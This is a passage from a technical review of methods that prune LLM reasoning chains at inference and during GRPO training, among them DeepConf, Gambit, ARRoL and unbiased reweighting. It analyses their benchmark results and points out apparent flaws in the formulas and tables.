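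A model can also be confident in incorrect reasoning, which Fu and colleagues name as a key limitation. When they kept only the most confident tenth of GPT-OSS-120B's finished chains on HMMT 2025, measuring confidence over each chain's last 2,048 tokens, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 88.9%.

### What happens at "Wait"

Reasoning models often write words like "wait" or "however" when they go back over earlier steps. Fu and colleagues observe that the model's confidence drops sharply where these words appear repeatedly, and argue that this disrupts the reasoning and leads to later errors.

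Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Prune as You Generate*, which introduces ARRoL, a method for pruning rollouts during training. They considered scoring rollouts by token confidence. In one of their examples, helpful reflective passages got low confidence, while formula-heavy passages with wrong reasoning got high confidence. This is direct evidence that a confidence rule can mark down useful reasoning, but one example can't show how often that happens.

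Xu and colleagues instead chose a small network that takes the policy's hidden states as input. On 4,000 rollouts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the network's scores correlated more strongly with correct final answers than the other score did, on both datasets. The rollouts came from 400 problems, so some of that advantage may come from distinguishing hard problems from easy ones.

Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, measured the drop in confidence at reflection words in 8,000 chains from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Confidence fell to 1.3 standard deviations below the chain's average on MATH-500 and 1.0 below on GSM8K, then recovered over about 50 tokens. The drop had the same shape in correct and incorrect chains. Incorrect chains contained slightly more reflection words, with 6.7 per thousand tokens against 5.8 on MATH-500 and 7.7 against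 6.9 on GSM8K.

Both views therefore have some support. Reflection is slightly more common in chains that fail, but it need not cause the failure, since a policy that has made a mistake has more to reconsider. A confidence rule penalises reflection about equally whether or not it fixes the attempt.

DeepConf's long window makes the penalty for a single reflection small. If confidence recovers steadily over 50 tokens, one "Wait" lowers a 2,048-token average by less than 0.02 standard deviations, but thirty in the same window lower it by almost half a standard deviation. The rule is therefore most likely to cut chains with many reflections close together, which may occur when the reasoning is making no progress or when it involves checking a difficult argument.

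### Confidence and length

DeepConf's score may largely reflect chain length. Mallappa compared correct and incorrect chains for the same problem. On MATH-500, ranking them from shortest to longest gave an AUC of 0.715, against 0.585 for DeepConf's lowest-window score. On GSM8K, the AUCs were 0.636 and 0.625. After a regression removed the part of DeepConf's score that length could explain, its AUC was 0.486 on MATH-500 and 0.520 on GSM8K, no better than chance.

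A longer chain has more windows, so its lowest window average tends to be lower. Most of this effect comes from slow drift in confidence, which averaging over 2,048 tokens does not remove. If confidence varied independently from token to token, averaging would smooth out the variation and the effect would almost disappear. In MATH-500 chains of at least 6,144 tokens, the lowest window average fell by 0.74 between token 2,048 and token 6,144. When Mallappa shuffled each chain's confidence values to remove the drift, it fell by 0.15. A rule based on the lowest window therefore becomes more likely to stop a chain the longer it runs, even if the reasoning has not got worse.

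Mallappa also simulated early stopping on the finished chains. On MATH-500, with half the compute of 16 full chains, majority voting with the best stopping rule reached 88.4% accuracy. Sampling fewer chains and finishing all of them reached 90.0%, a difference of about three problems out of 200. On GSM8K, the methods differed by at most 0.6 points with moderate compute. A fixed token limit was far worse on both benchmarks because it removed long chains that would have reached the right answer.

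These results come from one small model on fairly easy problems. Mallappa notes that DeepConf's reported gains are for much larger models and harder problems, where length and correctness may be related differently. Still, these results show that a pruning rule needs to beat simply starting fewer attempts.

### Gambit: replacing weak chains with branches

Pruning chains without replacing them leaves more and more GPU capacity idle. Yang and colleagues' method, Gambit, replaces each pruned chain with a new branch of a stronger one.

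Gambit treats a blank line as the end of a thought. At each blank line, a small network scores the thought from the policy's last-layer hidden state, and the chain's score is the average over its thoughts so far. In the main experiments, Gambit ran 256 chains. Every 200 tokens, it dropped the 16 lowest-scoring chains and started one new branch from each of the 16 highest-scoring eligible chains, which also continued. A chain became eligible only after generating 12,000 tokens of its own, because early scores are noisy. Each branch reused the stored computation for the prefix it shared with its parent, so only its new tokens required further computation. Gambit chose the final answer by a vote over the finished chains, weighted by their scores.

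When memory runs out, Gambit stops the lowest-scoring chain still running but keeps counting it among the 256. Otherwise, it would keep filling the gaps from the top one or two chains, and the search could narrow to just those.

The main experiments use the scorer from STEP, an earlier method that drops the lowest-scoring chain when memory fills up and does not replace it. Comparing Gambit with STEP therefore tests the effect of branching with the same scorer. The table shows some of the results as percentage accuracy, with millions of generated tokens per problem in brackets.

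| Policy and benchmark | 256 full chains | DeepConf | STEP | Gambit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2024 | 50.8 (7.62) | 58.3 (4.28) | 61.7 (4.02) | 65.0 (3.00) |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 86.7 (6.02) | 90.0 (3.27) | 86.7 (3.96) | 90.0 (3.07) |
| DeepSeek 8B, HMMT 2024 | 55.8 (8.47) | 60.0 (4.34) | 63.3 (4.15) | 65.6 (3.05) |
| DeepSeek 8B, AIME 2025 | 83.3 (6.76) | 81.7 (3.75) | 83.3 (3.71) | 85.8 (4.21) |
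| Phi-4 14B, HMMT 2025 | 73.3 (5.56) | 74.2 (3.02) | 75.0 (2.78) | 75.8 (1.75) |

The largest saving that Yang and colleagues report, 68.5% for Phi-4 on HMMT 2025, compares Gambit with 256 full chains. The saving compared with STEP is 37%. Their two headline accuracy gains, both with Qwen3-4B, also use different baselines. On HMMT 2024, Gambit scored 6.7 points higher than DeepConf, the headline gain, and 3.3 points higher than STEP. On AIME 2025, the headline gain is 3.3 points over STEP, or one problem out of 30, and Gambit tied with DeepConf.

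The results across all the tests are better evidence than these individual gains. Over three policies and five benchmarks, Gambit beat STEP in 12 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other three. With Phi-4, however, Gambit took longer than STEP on all five benchmarks, even though it used fewer tokens on each. Yang and colleagues explain that branching keeps more long chains running, whereas STEP's surviving chains tend to be shorter.

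Yang and colleagues also trained their own scorer, a small Transformer that reads the hidden states of all the thoughts so far. Giving the scorer more of the chain's history does not reliably improve the search. On HMMT 2024, replacing STEP's scorer with this one raised Gambit's accuracy from 65.6% to 69.4% for the DeepSeek model but lowered it from 65.0% to 61.7% for Qwen3-4B.

On some problems, hidden states help to find good prefixes. For one hard AIME problem, Yang and colleagues paused 64 chains midway, picked the one that a scorer adapted from STEP ranked highest, and continued it 64 times. Of these continuations, 87.5% were correct, compared with 6.2% of independent attempts. The average value of a randomly chosen prefix equals the policy's overall success rate, so if that rate is 6.2%, at most about 7% of prefixes can have a value of 0.875 or higher. The scorer is therefore unlikely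 to have picked this one by luck. Yang and colleagues give such figures for only two problems, including this one.

The benchmark results don't isolate the scorer's contribution, because Yang and colleagues did not include a run that pruned and branched at random. Such a run might save many of the same tokens, since new branches would still reuse their parents' prefixes. Random swaps would leave the expected share of correct answers roughly unchanged, so comparing the run's accuracy with Gambit's would show how much the scores contribute.

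### Why random pruning is the control

A good attempt can often survive pruning even when the verifier's scores are useless. Suppose a search keeps four of eight branches. If six of the eight lead to equally good answers, any four include at least one of them. If only one leads to the best answer, random pruning still keeps it half the time. A survival rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate for random pruning on the same branches.

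In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) faced this problem with a looped model, which passes each token through the same layers several times. At several points, the search made slightly altered copies of the model's hidden state. A probe, a small classifier that reads hidden states, then chose at most eight branches to continue. On nine tasks that the probe had not seen in training, the branch with the best final answer survived 96 of 99 pruning decisions.

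But the alterations rarely changed the outcome. Across all 48 tasks, 92.8% of the copies ended with the same reward as their parent. In 35 tasks, every branch earned the same reward, so any pruning would have kept a branch with the top reward. Kirin estimates that only about five tasks could have shown a difference between the probe and random pruning, and concludes that the data do not show that the probe does better than chance. Even if the 97% were genuine, the best branch would survive all eleven decisions in a task only 72% of the time, assuming the decisions are independent.

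In a later test, Kirin used a probe to prune ordinary sampled answers to 180 logic questions. The policy had already written six full answers to each question, and Kirin replayed the pruning on them. The probe kept the two answers that scored highest after 80 tokens, then picked one of them based on their full text. It picked a correct answer for 45.6% of the questions, which was better than 95% of random prunings with the same budget, so the early scores carried some information.

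Beating random pruning does not show that pruning is worth doing. Finishing three answers and letting the same probe pick one gave 40.6%. The 5-point difference between this and pruning could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.2 to +12.2). Pruning would also have generated slightly more tokens, 868 per question against 814, because it starts six answers to finish two.

Probes can also learn different signals from different tasks. On another set of logic questions, Kirin trained a probe on the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of each attempt, before any answer was stated. Among 237 pairs of correct and incorrect attempts at the same question, the probe scored the correct attempt higher in 71%. The figure was 76% for pairs where the incorrect attempt would state its answer first, but only 52% for the others, so the probe seems mostly to have detected attempts that were heading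 for an early, wrong answer. In Mallappa's mathematics chains, shorter attempts were more often correct, so a scorer that learned from these logic questions to score quick attempts low could prune the better attempts in mathematics.

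## ARRoL: pruning training rollouts to balance successes and failures

ARRoL, the training method that Xu and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, drops pruned rollouts from training. It aims for an even mix of successes and failures, whereas search methods keep the attempts that look most likely to succeed. On an easy task, ARRoL therefore stops rollouts that would probably have succeeded.

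### Why an even mix should help

A group in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails gives GRPO no training signal, because all its advantages are zero. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the advantages in a mixed group always add up to zero, so the total push towards the successes equals the total push away from the failures.

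*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reduces the update from one group to a product:

update = σ × (mean success direction − mean failure direction)

A rollout's direction is the change in the policy's weights that would make that rollout more likely. The factor σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is √(k(G − k)) / G for k successes among G rollouts. It is 0 when all the rollouts succeed or all fail. In a group of sixteen, it is 0.24 with one success, 0.43 with four, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 with eight. Xu and colleagues cite a similar theoretical result and conclude that pruning should bring each group's share of successes close to one half.

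The gain in σ is modest. In a group of sixteen rollouts with four successes, removing eight failures raises σ from 0.43 to 0.5, which makes the update 15% larger. A higher learning rate would also enlarge updates, but by the same factor for every task.

Removing rollouts also makes the update noisier. Suppose that the directions of individual rollouts vary independently and by the same amount. With n₊ successes and n₋ failures, the precision of the difference between the two mean directions (the inverse of its variance) is then proportional to

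n₊ × n₋ / (n₊ + n₋)

The full group of 4 successes and 12 failures has a precision of 3. Perfectly balanced halving leaves 4 of each, for a precision of 2, while random halving typically leaves 2 successes and 6 failures, for a precision of 1.5. By this measure, balanced pruning is better than random pruning, but the full group still gives the most precise update.

Pruning also can't turn a unanimous group, such as sixteen failures, into a mixed one, and it can make a mixed group unanimous by removing all of its successes or all of its failures. On a task that the policy solves 5% of the time, randomly removing half of a group's sixteen rollouts lowers its chance of containing a success from 56% to 34%. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of problems on which every rollout fails and the model's relative performance.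 Weak policies fail more often, so the correlation doesn't show that these all-failure groups impede training, but they are a large part of the problem that balancing doesn't address.

Other methods address unanimous groups more directly. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the group mean with a fixed reference, so every success gets an advantage of +1 and every failure gets −1, even in a group with no successes. *DRIFT* (2026) concentrates full-strength GRPO updates on tasks with success rates between 0.2 and 0.8, where, by its estimate, at least 83.2% of groups will be mixed.

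### From a score to a random draw

ARRoL's verifier is a quality head, a two-layer network with 128 hidden units that takes the policy's hidden states as input and predicts whether a rollout will succeed. The head trains alongside the policy, using the checker's results on finished rollouts as labels, and its training signal does not change the policy's weights. For a sequence of 2,048 tokens, the head adds about 0.007% to the computation of an 8-billion-parameter policy.

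The generation software scores each rollout once, at token 512. Xu and colleagues chose this point because the correlation between the head's scores and final correctness stopped rising there. But they pooled rollouts from 400 problems, so the correlation may partly reflect differences in problem difficulty, as it did for Li and colleagues' critic. The plateau is therefore weak evidence that the head can distinguish correct from incorrect rollouts in the same group.

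The scale of the scores can shift as training proceeds, so ARRoL converts each score into an estimated probability of success, q. It divides the range of scores into 128 bins and counts the successes and failures among recent finished rollouts in each bin. q is the share of successes in the bin, with some smoothing for bins that hold few rollouts. If a bin holds six successes and two failures, a new rollout that scores in that range gets a q of 0.75.

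The survival probability of rollout i is

p_i = κ + δ + λ(ρ − q_i)

Here κ is the share of rollouts to keep, ρ is the desired share of successes, and λ is the strength of the correction. All three are 0.5 in the main experiments. The shift δ makes the average survival probability over recent rollouts equal κ. ARRoL then limits p_i to a fixed range, so that every rollout has some chance of surviving, and keeps each rollout with probability p_i.

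The formula as printed can't be right for hard tasks, because it always lowers the survival probability as q rises. Suppose every task has four rollouts that will succeed, each with a q of 0.8, and twelve that will fail, each with a q of 0.2. Under the printed formula, each success has a 27.5% chance of surviving and each failure has a 57.5% chance. On average, 1.1 successes and 6.9 failures remain, so the share of successes falls from 25% to 14%. If the correction had the opposite sign, the chances would be 72.5% and 42.5%, and the share would rise to 36%.

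Xu and colleagues' own theory supports the second version on hard tasks, because their lemma implies that when successes are below the target share, one should remove a rollout with a below-average chance of success. Their measurements are consistent with this. With the 4-billion-parameter policy, the average share of successes during training was 0.40 with ARRoL and 0.32 with random pruning. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the shares were 0.23 and 0.14. A better policy could also explain the higher shares with ARRoL, but the experiments probably used a rule that changes direction with the difficulty of the task, even though the appendix gives only the one formula.

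The theory offers little assurance. The lemma fails near the target of one half, where a single removal can overshoot. For example, three rollouts with success probabilities of 1, 0.3 and 0.3 average 0.53, but removing the first leaves an average of 0.3, which is further from the target. A second result bounds how far the survivors' share of successes can be from the target after one removal. For groups of sixteen and 95% confidence, the bound allows 0.35 for chance alone, so even with perfect predictions it could guarantee only a share between 0.15 and 0.85.

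The timing of the check creates another imbalance. Rollouts that finish before token 512 always survive because they are never checked, while about half of the longer ones are pruned. If a task has both short and long correct solutions, the short ones influence the update more than they would without pruning. Xu and colleagues don't report how many rollouts finish that early.

### Which successes are lost

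If ARRoL works as intended, its effect on unusual correct solutions depends on how hard the task is. On an easy task, where twelve of sixteen rollouts succeed, it mostly prunes rollouts with high scores. The head may give a correct solution a low score if its method is unfamiliar, which makes that solution more likely to survive than a conventional one. Losing some conventional solutions does little harm because others remain.

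On a hard task, ARRoL favours rollouts with high scores, so it is more likely to prune an unfamiliar solution, even though that solution may be the group's only success. It can also prune rollouts with high scores. In the example with the corrected sign, ARRoL prunes each success with probability 27.5%. If a group's only success had the same chance of being pruned, the group would be left with only failures more than a quarter of the time, compared with half the time under random halving.

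### Accuracy

Xu and colleagues trained three Qwen-3 base models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the Llama model. They used about 17,000 mathematics problems with integer answers, and groups of sixteen responses, each up to 8,192 tokens long. ARRoL started pruning only after the first 20 steps, so that the head and the bins had some data to start from. Besides GRPO, they tested its later variant DAPO on the smallest Qwen model.

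They reported average accuracy on three larger benchmarks: MATH-500, Minerva (272 problems, mostly from MIT courses) and OlympiadBench. They reported pass@16 on AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which have 100 problems in total. The table separates these two groups. Each pair of numbers gives the result of ordinary training, then the result with ARRoL.

| Policy and method | Average of three larger benchmarks, % | AMC and AIME problems solved, of 100 | Reported gain over all six, points | Speed-up |
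|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-1.7B, GRPO | 32.36, 33.34 | 41, 45 | 2.30 | 1.61× |
| Qwen-3-4B, GRPO | 47.30, 47.35 | 58, 63 | 2.53 | 1.63× |
| Qwen-3-8B, GRPO | 49.43, 49.61 | 67, 72 | 2.87 | 1.62× |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | 9.92, 12.48 | 22, 25 | 2.86 | 1.67× |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, DAPO | 34.52, 34.68 | 42, 47 | 2.99 | 1.70× |

The reported gains of 2.30 to 2.99 points depend heavily on a few problems. Each benchmark has the same weight in the average, so solving one more AIME problem raises the average by 0.56 points. The 8-billion-parameter model's ten-point gain on AIME 2024 comes from solving three more problems out of 30. For that model and the 4-billion-parameter one, five additional AMC and AIME problems account for nearly the whole average gain, and accuracy on the larger benchmarks barely changed.

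ARRoL solved more AMC and AIME problems in all five comparisons, which is harder to attribute to luck than any single result. But Xu and colleagues give no error bars, and two training runs with the same settings can differ by a few problems. The Llama results are the strongest evidence for balancing, since accuracy rose on all six benchmarks, including from 24.2% to 29.0% on MATH-500. Successes were also rarest for this model, so balancing could help it most.

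The table comparing ARRoL with random pruning appears to have the wrong column headings. The columns are labeled AMC and the two AIME sets, but for both models, ARRoL's scores in them are identical to its scores on MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench in the main results. The version published in July has the same headings. If the columns show those three larger benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 47.30% with GRPO, 45.93% with random pruning and 47.35% with ARRoL. The Llama model averaged 9.92%, 9.38% and 12.48%, respectively.

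On this reading, halving the groups at random lowered the Qwen model's score by 1.4 points, and using the quality head to choose which rollouts to keep recovered the loss. This roughly fits the precision calculation, which predicts that ARRoL would fall slightly short of full groups rather than match them. On the larger benchmarks, ARRoL gave this model the same accuracy in less time. There is no comparison with random pruning on the AMC and AIME problems, where the Qwen models made most of their gains.

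Xu and colleagues also report that ARRoL made groups more balanced, but their numbers may not describe individual groups. They report the average of s(1 − s), where s is a group's share of successes. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this average rose from 0.21 with random pruning to 0.23 with ARRoL. With eight random survivors per group and an average share of 0.32, the average should be at most about 0.19, because shares would vary between groups by chance even if every task were equally hard. The reported 0.21 is close to 0.32 × 0.68, or 0.22, the value for all rollouts pooled together. A pooled figure doesn't measure balance within groups, since a batch in which half the groups had only successes and half had only failures would get the highest possible value, 0.25.

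### Speed

Training ran 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast with ARRoL. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues broke the time down by phase.

| Phase | GRPO, seconds | ARRoL, seconds | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts | 106.82 | 72.96 | 1.46× |
| Computing log-probabilities | 18.40 | 10.02 | 1.84× |
| Updating the policy | 63.05 | 30.26 | 2.08× |

Generation speeds up the least because ARRoL can't prune a rollout until it reaches token 512 or finishes. If generation time were proportional to the number of tokens, these figures would imply an average response of roughly 1,400 tokens, so the head would score a typical response based on more than a third of it. With much longer responses, pruning at token 512 would save a larger share of generation time, but the head's score would be based on a much smaller part of each response.

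More than half of the time saved comes from the two later phases, which would be just as fast if the developer finished all sixteen rollouts and then discarded half. By these figures, that approach would run about 1.28 times as fast as GRPO. Because the true rewards would be known, it could also balance each group without a verifier and would never discard a group's only success by mistake. Stopping rollouts during generation raises the speed-up from 1.28 to about 1.66, but makes training subject to the head's errors. Xu and colleagues mention earlier methods that discard finished rollouts but don't include them in their accuracy comparisons.

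Another experiment with the 1.7-billion-parameter model varied the share of rollouts that ARRoL keeps. Average accuracy on the three larger benchmarks was 32.36% with no pruning, 32.68% when ARRoL kept three quarters of the rollouts, 33.34% when it kept half, and 32.46% when it kept one quarter. Pruning made training 1.17, 1.61 and 2.33 times as fast, respectively. All four accuracies lie within one point, so they are little evidence that moderate pruning improves learning. The result for keeping one quarter is more striking, because training on about four rollouts per task matched the accuracy of training on sixteen in less than half the time. However, there was no comparison with random pruning at the same rate, so it is unclear how much of this result is due to the quality head.

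In a test of 50 training steps with the same model, ARRoL beat GRPO on OlympiadBench only when it had a warm-up. GRPO scored 29.26%, while ARRoL scored 27.15% with no warm-up, 29.56% with 5 warm-up steps and 29.86% with 20. Pruning with an untrained head thus lowered the score by about two points, while pruning with a trained one raised it by at most 0.6. In the main results, however, GRPO scored only 18.55% on this benchmark after the full training run. The paper does not explain the difference, so the two sets of results may not be comparable.

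As further evidence of speed, Xu and colleagues plot training reward against elapsed time, and ARRoL reaches the same reward sooner than GRPO. But a pruned rollout has no reward, so ARRoL's curve can average only the rollouts that were kept. On hard tasks, pruning is meant to raise the share of successes among those rollouts, so ARRoL's curve can be higher than GRPO's even if its policy is no better.

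### Pushing harder against the remaining failures

In a group of sixteen rollouts with four successes, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Dropping eight of the failures changes these to +1 and −1. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the general rule that the advantage of a success is the square root of the ratio of failures to successes.

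Pruning lowers the advantage of each success, but the push on the policy also depends on the number of rollouts, because GRPO divides the sum over a group by that number. If GRPO divides by sixteen before pruning and by eight afterwards, the weight of each success rises slightly, from 0.108 to 0.125, while the weight of each remaining failure rises by a factor of about three and a half, from 0.036 to 0.125. Whatever the divisor, pruning raises the weight of a failure from a third of that of a success to the same level.

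A toy policy shows which responses this extra push affects. Suppose the policy can give only three responses: a correct one with probability 25%, a plausible wrong one with 25% and an obviously wrong one with 50%. A typical group of sixteen contains four correct responses, four plausible wrong ones and eight obviously wrong ones. A small update on the full group raises the probability of the correct response by 0.126 times the step size. It lowers the probability of the obviously wrong response by 0.108 times the step size and that of the plausible wrong one by 0.018 times.

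If the verifier prunes all eight obviously wrong responses, the correct response gains almost the same amount, 0.125. But the whole gain comes from the plausible wrong response, and the obviously wrong one keeps its probability of 50%. The policy would keep producing obvious failures during training, using 512 tokens on each, and after training, when no verifier removes them.

ARRoL's random draw makes this effect weaker than in the toy example. If an obvious failure has a 42.5% chance of surviving, as in the earlier calculation, the policy still gets some correction for it. But failures with higher scores survive more often, so training disproportionately pushes the policy away from failed attempts that looked promising.

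That could help or hurt. A success and a failure that differ only in their last few steps make a useful pair, because the updates from the shared steps largely cancel out and leave the difference. But GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Suppose a geometric solution is sound until an arithmetic slip at the end, and no other rollout in the group uses geometry. The update makes the geometric steps less likely, with no success to offset it, and pruning the other failures strengthens this effect. The policy could then learn to avoid a good method that the verifier had rated highly.

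ARRoL describes no correction for this shift. Its appendix on survival probabilities does not reweight the surviving rollouts, although knowing each rollout's chance of survival, one could weight the survivors to represent the pruned ones too.

### Labels that never arrive

A pruned rollout never reaches the checker, and ARRoL excludes it from the quality head's training loss, so the head learns only from rollouts that survive. If the head wrongly scored every rollout of some kind below a fixed cut-off, it would get no labels for that kind, and the error could become permanent.

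Random survival largely prevents this. Two rollouts with the same score have the same chance of surviving, so the survivors in a bin should succeed about as often as the pruned rollouts would have. Pruning therefore leaves fewer examples for the bin's estimate but does not bias it. A type of rollout that the head wrongly scores low still gets some labels, though fewer. The number depends on the lower limit on survival probability, which Xu and colleagues do not report.

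Some distortion remains because the head, a small network, will tend to fit the kinds of rollout that survive most often. The shift δ also relies on recent finished rollouts, which overrepresent scores that make survival likely. In the earlier example with the corrected sign, this would lower the share of rollouts kept from the intended 50% to about 46%. The appendix contains no correction for missing labels either.

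The missing labels also make the head's errors hard to measure. Xu and colleagues report that its predictions were right about 80% of the time, and 82.37% with the 1.7-billion-parameter model. But that model's average reward stayed below about 0.2 in the plotted training run, so predicting failure for every rollout would have been right at least about 80% of the time. The head's accuracy would be more impressive if it was measured on rollouts with more successes, but the paper doesn't describe the rollouts it used.

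The head's scores do seem informative for finished answers. Xu and colleagues used them to weight a vote over 32 answers, and the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 50.5% on AMC and the two AIME sets, compared with 42.2% using DeepConf's confidence scores. This shows little about how well the head can judge a rollout at token 512.

Xu and colleagues do not report finishing a random sample of the pruned rollouts, which would show how many would have succeeded. Precog-RM, a method for agents described in *Divergent Paths* (2026), can partly avoid this problem by finishing a set number of rollouts in each group.

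### Variety among the solutions

Xu and colleagues say that giving every rollout a chance to survive preserves the diversity of exploration, but they did not measure the diversity of solutions. The closest evidence is pass@16 on the AMC and AIME problems. If training with ARRoL had made the policy's attempts much more alike, pass@16 would probably have fallen, yet it improved overall for every model. However, pass@16 counts solved problems, not methods, so a policy that switched from geometry to calculus and solved the same problems would score just as well.

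Pruning by hidden states may reduce variety. In a study of pruning at answer time, *Direct Pass@k Optimization for Thought Pruning*, Salmani, Javanmard and colleagues (2026) argue that the prefixes a probe ranks highest tend to resemble each other, so the probe can be wrong about all of them at once. Their method chooses the surviving prefixes as a set. It estimates each prefix's chance of success and uses the similarity of the hidden states to estimate which prefixes would fail together. On eight reasoning models, it did better than methods that considered only quality or only diversity, especially when a moderate number of prefixes survived.

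ARRoL decides separately whether to prune each rollout, ignoring how similar it is to the others. It can therefore keep a balanced group of four successes and four failures whose successes all use the same method.

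## Reweighting the rollouts that survive pruning

If a training method prunes at random, it can record each rollout's chance of survival and use it to correct the update. The correction is called inverse-probability weighting. Suppose a rollout would contribute g to the update and survives with probability p. If the method multiplies every survivor's contribution by 1/p, the expected contribution is

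p × (g/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = g

which is what the rollout would have contributed without pruning. A rare correct strategy that survives one time in five contributes nothing in four cases and counts five times in the fifth. The verifier doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, because p is the probability the pruning rule actually used, not an estimate of success. A poor verifier makes the updates noisier but doesn't shift their average.

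ARRoL draws its survivors at random but does not use these weights. In the earlier example of a hard task, successes survived with probability 72.5% and failures with probability 42.5%. On average, 2.9 successes and 5.1 failures survived. Weighting each success by 1.38 and each failure by 2.35 would bring those averages back to the original 4 and 12.

If a rollout passes several checks, p is the product of its chances of surviving each one. With ten checks and an 80% chance of surviving each, p is about 11%, so each survivor would count about nine times.

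### When the weights fail

Reweighting cannot correct for pruning when a rollout's survival probability p is zero, and a fixed threshold makes p zero for every rollout that scores below it. If a verifier always scores geometric openings below the threshold, no geometric rollout survives to be reweighted, and giving the calculus rollouts more weight does not replace the missing ones.

A small minimum chance of survival solves this in principle, but the updates become noisy. The variance that pruning adds to one rollout's contribution is

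g² × (1 − p) / p

With p = 0.2, the standard deviation is twice the size of the contribution. With p = 0.01, it is about ten times the size of the contribution, and the policy would learn from such a rollout once in a hundred cases, with a hundredfold weight. Many training programs limit the size of an update, which would cut off much of this rare, large contribution and bring the bias back.

For a given expected number of survivors, the added variance is smallest when p is proportional to the size of g. This favours pruning rollouts that would change the policy little, whether or not they are likely to fail. In a GRPO group with rewards of 0 and 1, the more common outcome has the smaller advantage in absolute value. That outcome is failure on hard tasks and success on easy ones.

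### Pruning after the reward is known

*Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds these weights into GRPO without using a learned verifier. The method skips some tasks before generation, which saves the computation of generating their rollouts. For the remaining tasks, the policy completes every rollout, and the method drops some only after computing all the rewards and advantages. Dropping them therefore saves computation in the update but not in generation.

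The method chooses which rollouts to drop by comparing the size of each advantage with the group's average size. It keeps every rollout above the average and prunes the others at a set rate of up to 90%. In a group with four successes among sixteen rollouts, the advantages have a size of 1.73 for successes and 0.58 for failures. The average is 0.87, so the method can drop only failures. If it drops half of them, each remaining failure counts twice.

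The method scores each task by its average advantage size in the last epoch (one pass through the training tasks) in which the policy attempted it, then skips a set share of the lower-scoring half. A task scores zero, the lowest possible score, if its rollouts all failed or all succeeded. This particularly affects hard tasks. If the policy solves a task 5% of the time, a group of five rollouts, the size used in most of the experiments, has a 77% chance of containing only failures. At a pruning rate of 90%, the task then has a 10% chance of another attempt in each epoch. If it stays in the lower half, it has a 23% chance of never being attempted again during the 14 epochs in which the method skips tasks. The weights preserve the task's average influence across many training runs, but a single run may miss its rare successes.

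### What the proof leaves out

Zhu and colleagues prove that the weighted update has the same expected value as the full one, ignoring GRPO's limit on large policy changes and its penalty for moving away from a reference model. The proof treats each rollout's advantage as fixed before pruning. This is correct for their method because it computes the group's mean and standard deviation from all the rollouts, but it would not be for a method that stops rollouts before they have rewards.

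In the ARRoL example, the survivors' mean reward is about 0.36, while the full group's is 0.25. Multiplying the advantages by 1/p does not correct that mean. The error has a limited effect because a constant added to every advantage cancels out on average, since the policy can't make all responses more likely at once. But the cancellation is not exact, because GRPO includes each rollout's own reward in the mean it subtracts and also divides by the survivors' standard deviation. One solution is to compute each rollout's baseline from the other survivors, with their rewards also weighted by 1/p, and to leave out the division.

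The published algorithm also differs from the proof in a way that matters for small groups, because it prunes a fixed fraction of the rollouts at risk, rounded down. If a group of five has one success and four failures, and the pruning rate is 90%, the algorithm drops three failures and keeps one. If it chooses them at random, each failure has a one in four chance of surviving. But the weight formula uses one in ten, so the surviving failure counts as ten failures instead of four. With four successes and one failure, the surviving success is overweighted by the same factor. If the code follows the published algorithm, the method is biased at the pruning rate that gives its largest speed-ups. At a rate of 50%, the weight is correct with four rollouts at risk, but with three it is 2 instead of 1.5.

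### Speed and accuracy

The table shows results on the test problems of MATH after training on the same dataset. Both pruning rates were 90%.

| Policy | GRPO, % | With pruning, % | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 49.38 | 48.96 | 1.54× |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.00 | 80.15 | 2.37× |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.84 | 72.33 | 2.08× |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.42 | 79.12 | 1.90× |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 82.17 | 85.52 | 4.87× |
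| Qwen3-32B | 80.43 | 83.73 | 2.57× |

At these rates, the method skips 45% of the tasks, so generation should take at least 55% of its former time. The largest speed-ups must therefore come mainly from faster updates or from packing, which fits several short prompts into one sequence. On its own, dropping half of the completions made training the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models 1.15 to 1.39 times as fast. This is close to the 1.28 times estimated from ARRoL's timings for finishing every rollout and then discarding half.

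On six mathematics benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 36.80% with pruning and 33.44% with GRPO. Half of that gain comes from AIME 2024, where the score rose from 7.5% to 17.5%, or from 9 to 21 correct answers in 120 attempts. Responses were capped at 1,024 tokens in training and testing, so the results are weak evidence about long chains of thought.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to a focus on the most informative rollouts, but the weights are meant to cancel any such focus. With exact weights, the update equals GRPO's on average and is noisier because the pruning is random, which gives no reason to expect better accuracy. The overweighting caused by rounding might have helped by accident. Packing also puts more prompts into each batch, which itself changes the training, and some of the differences may be chance variation between runs.

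Their experiments do not show whether the weights matter, because none of the comparisons removes the weights while pruning the same rollouts. They did test the reverse of the pruning rule on grade-school problems, dropping the rollouts with large advantages. Accuracy was 93.52%, against 94.01% with the normal rule and 93.85% with GRPO. With about 1,300 test problems, these differences are only a few answers. Reversing the rule for choosing which tasks to prune lowered accuracy more, from 94.24% to 93.08%.

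The noise did grow, and at a pruning rate of 90%, the paper's bound allows the variance from differences between rollouts on the same task to be about three times as large as in full training. The bound compares single weighted rollouts, so it excludes the extra noise from averaging over fewer of them.

### Filling in the unseen remainder

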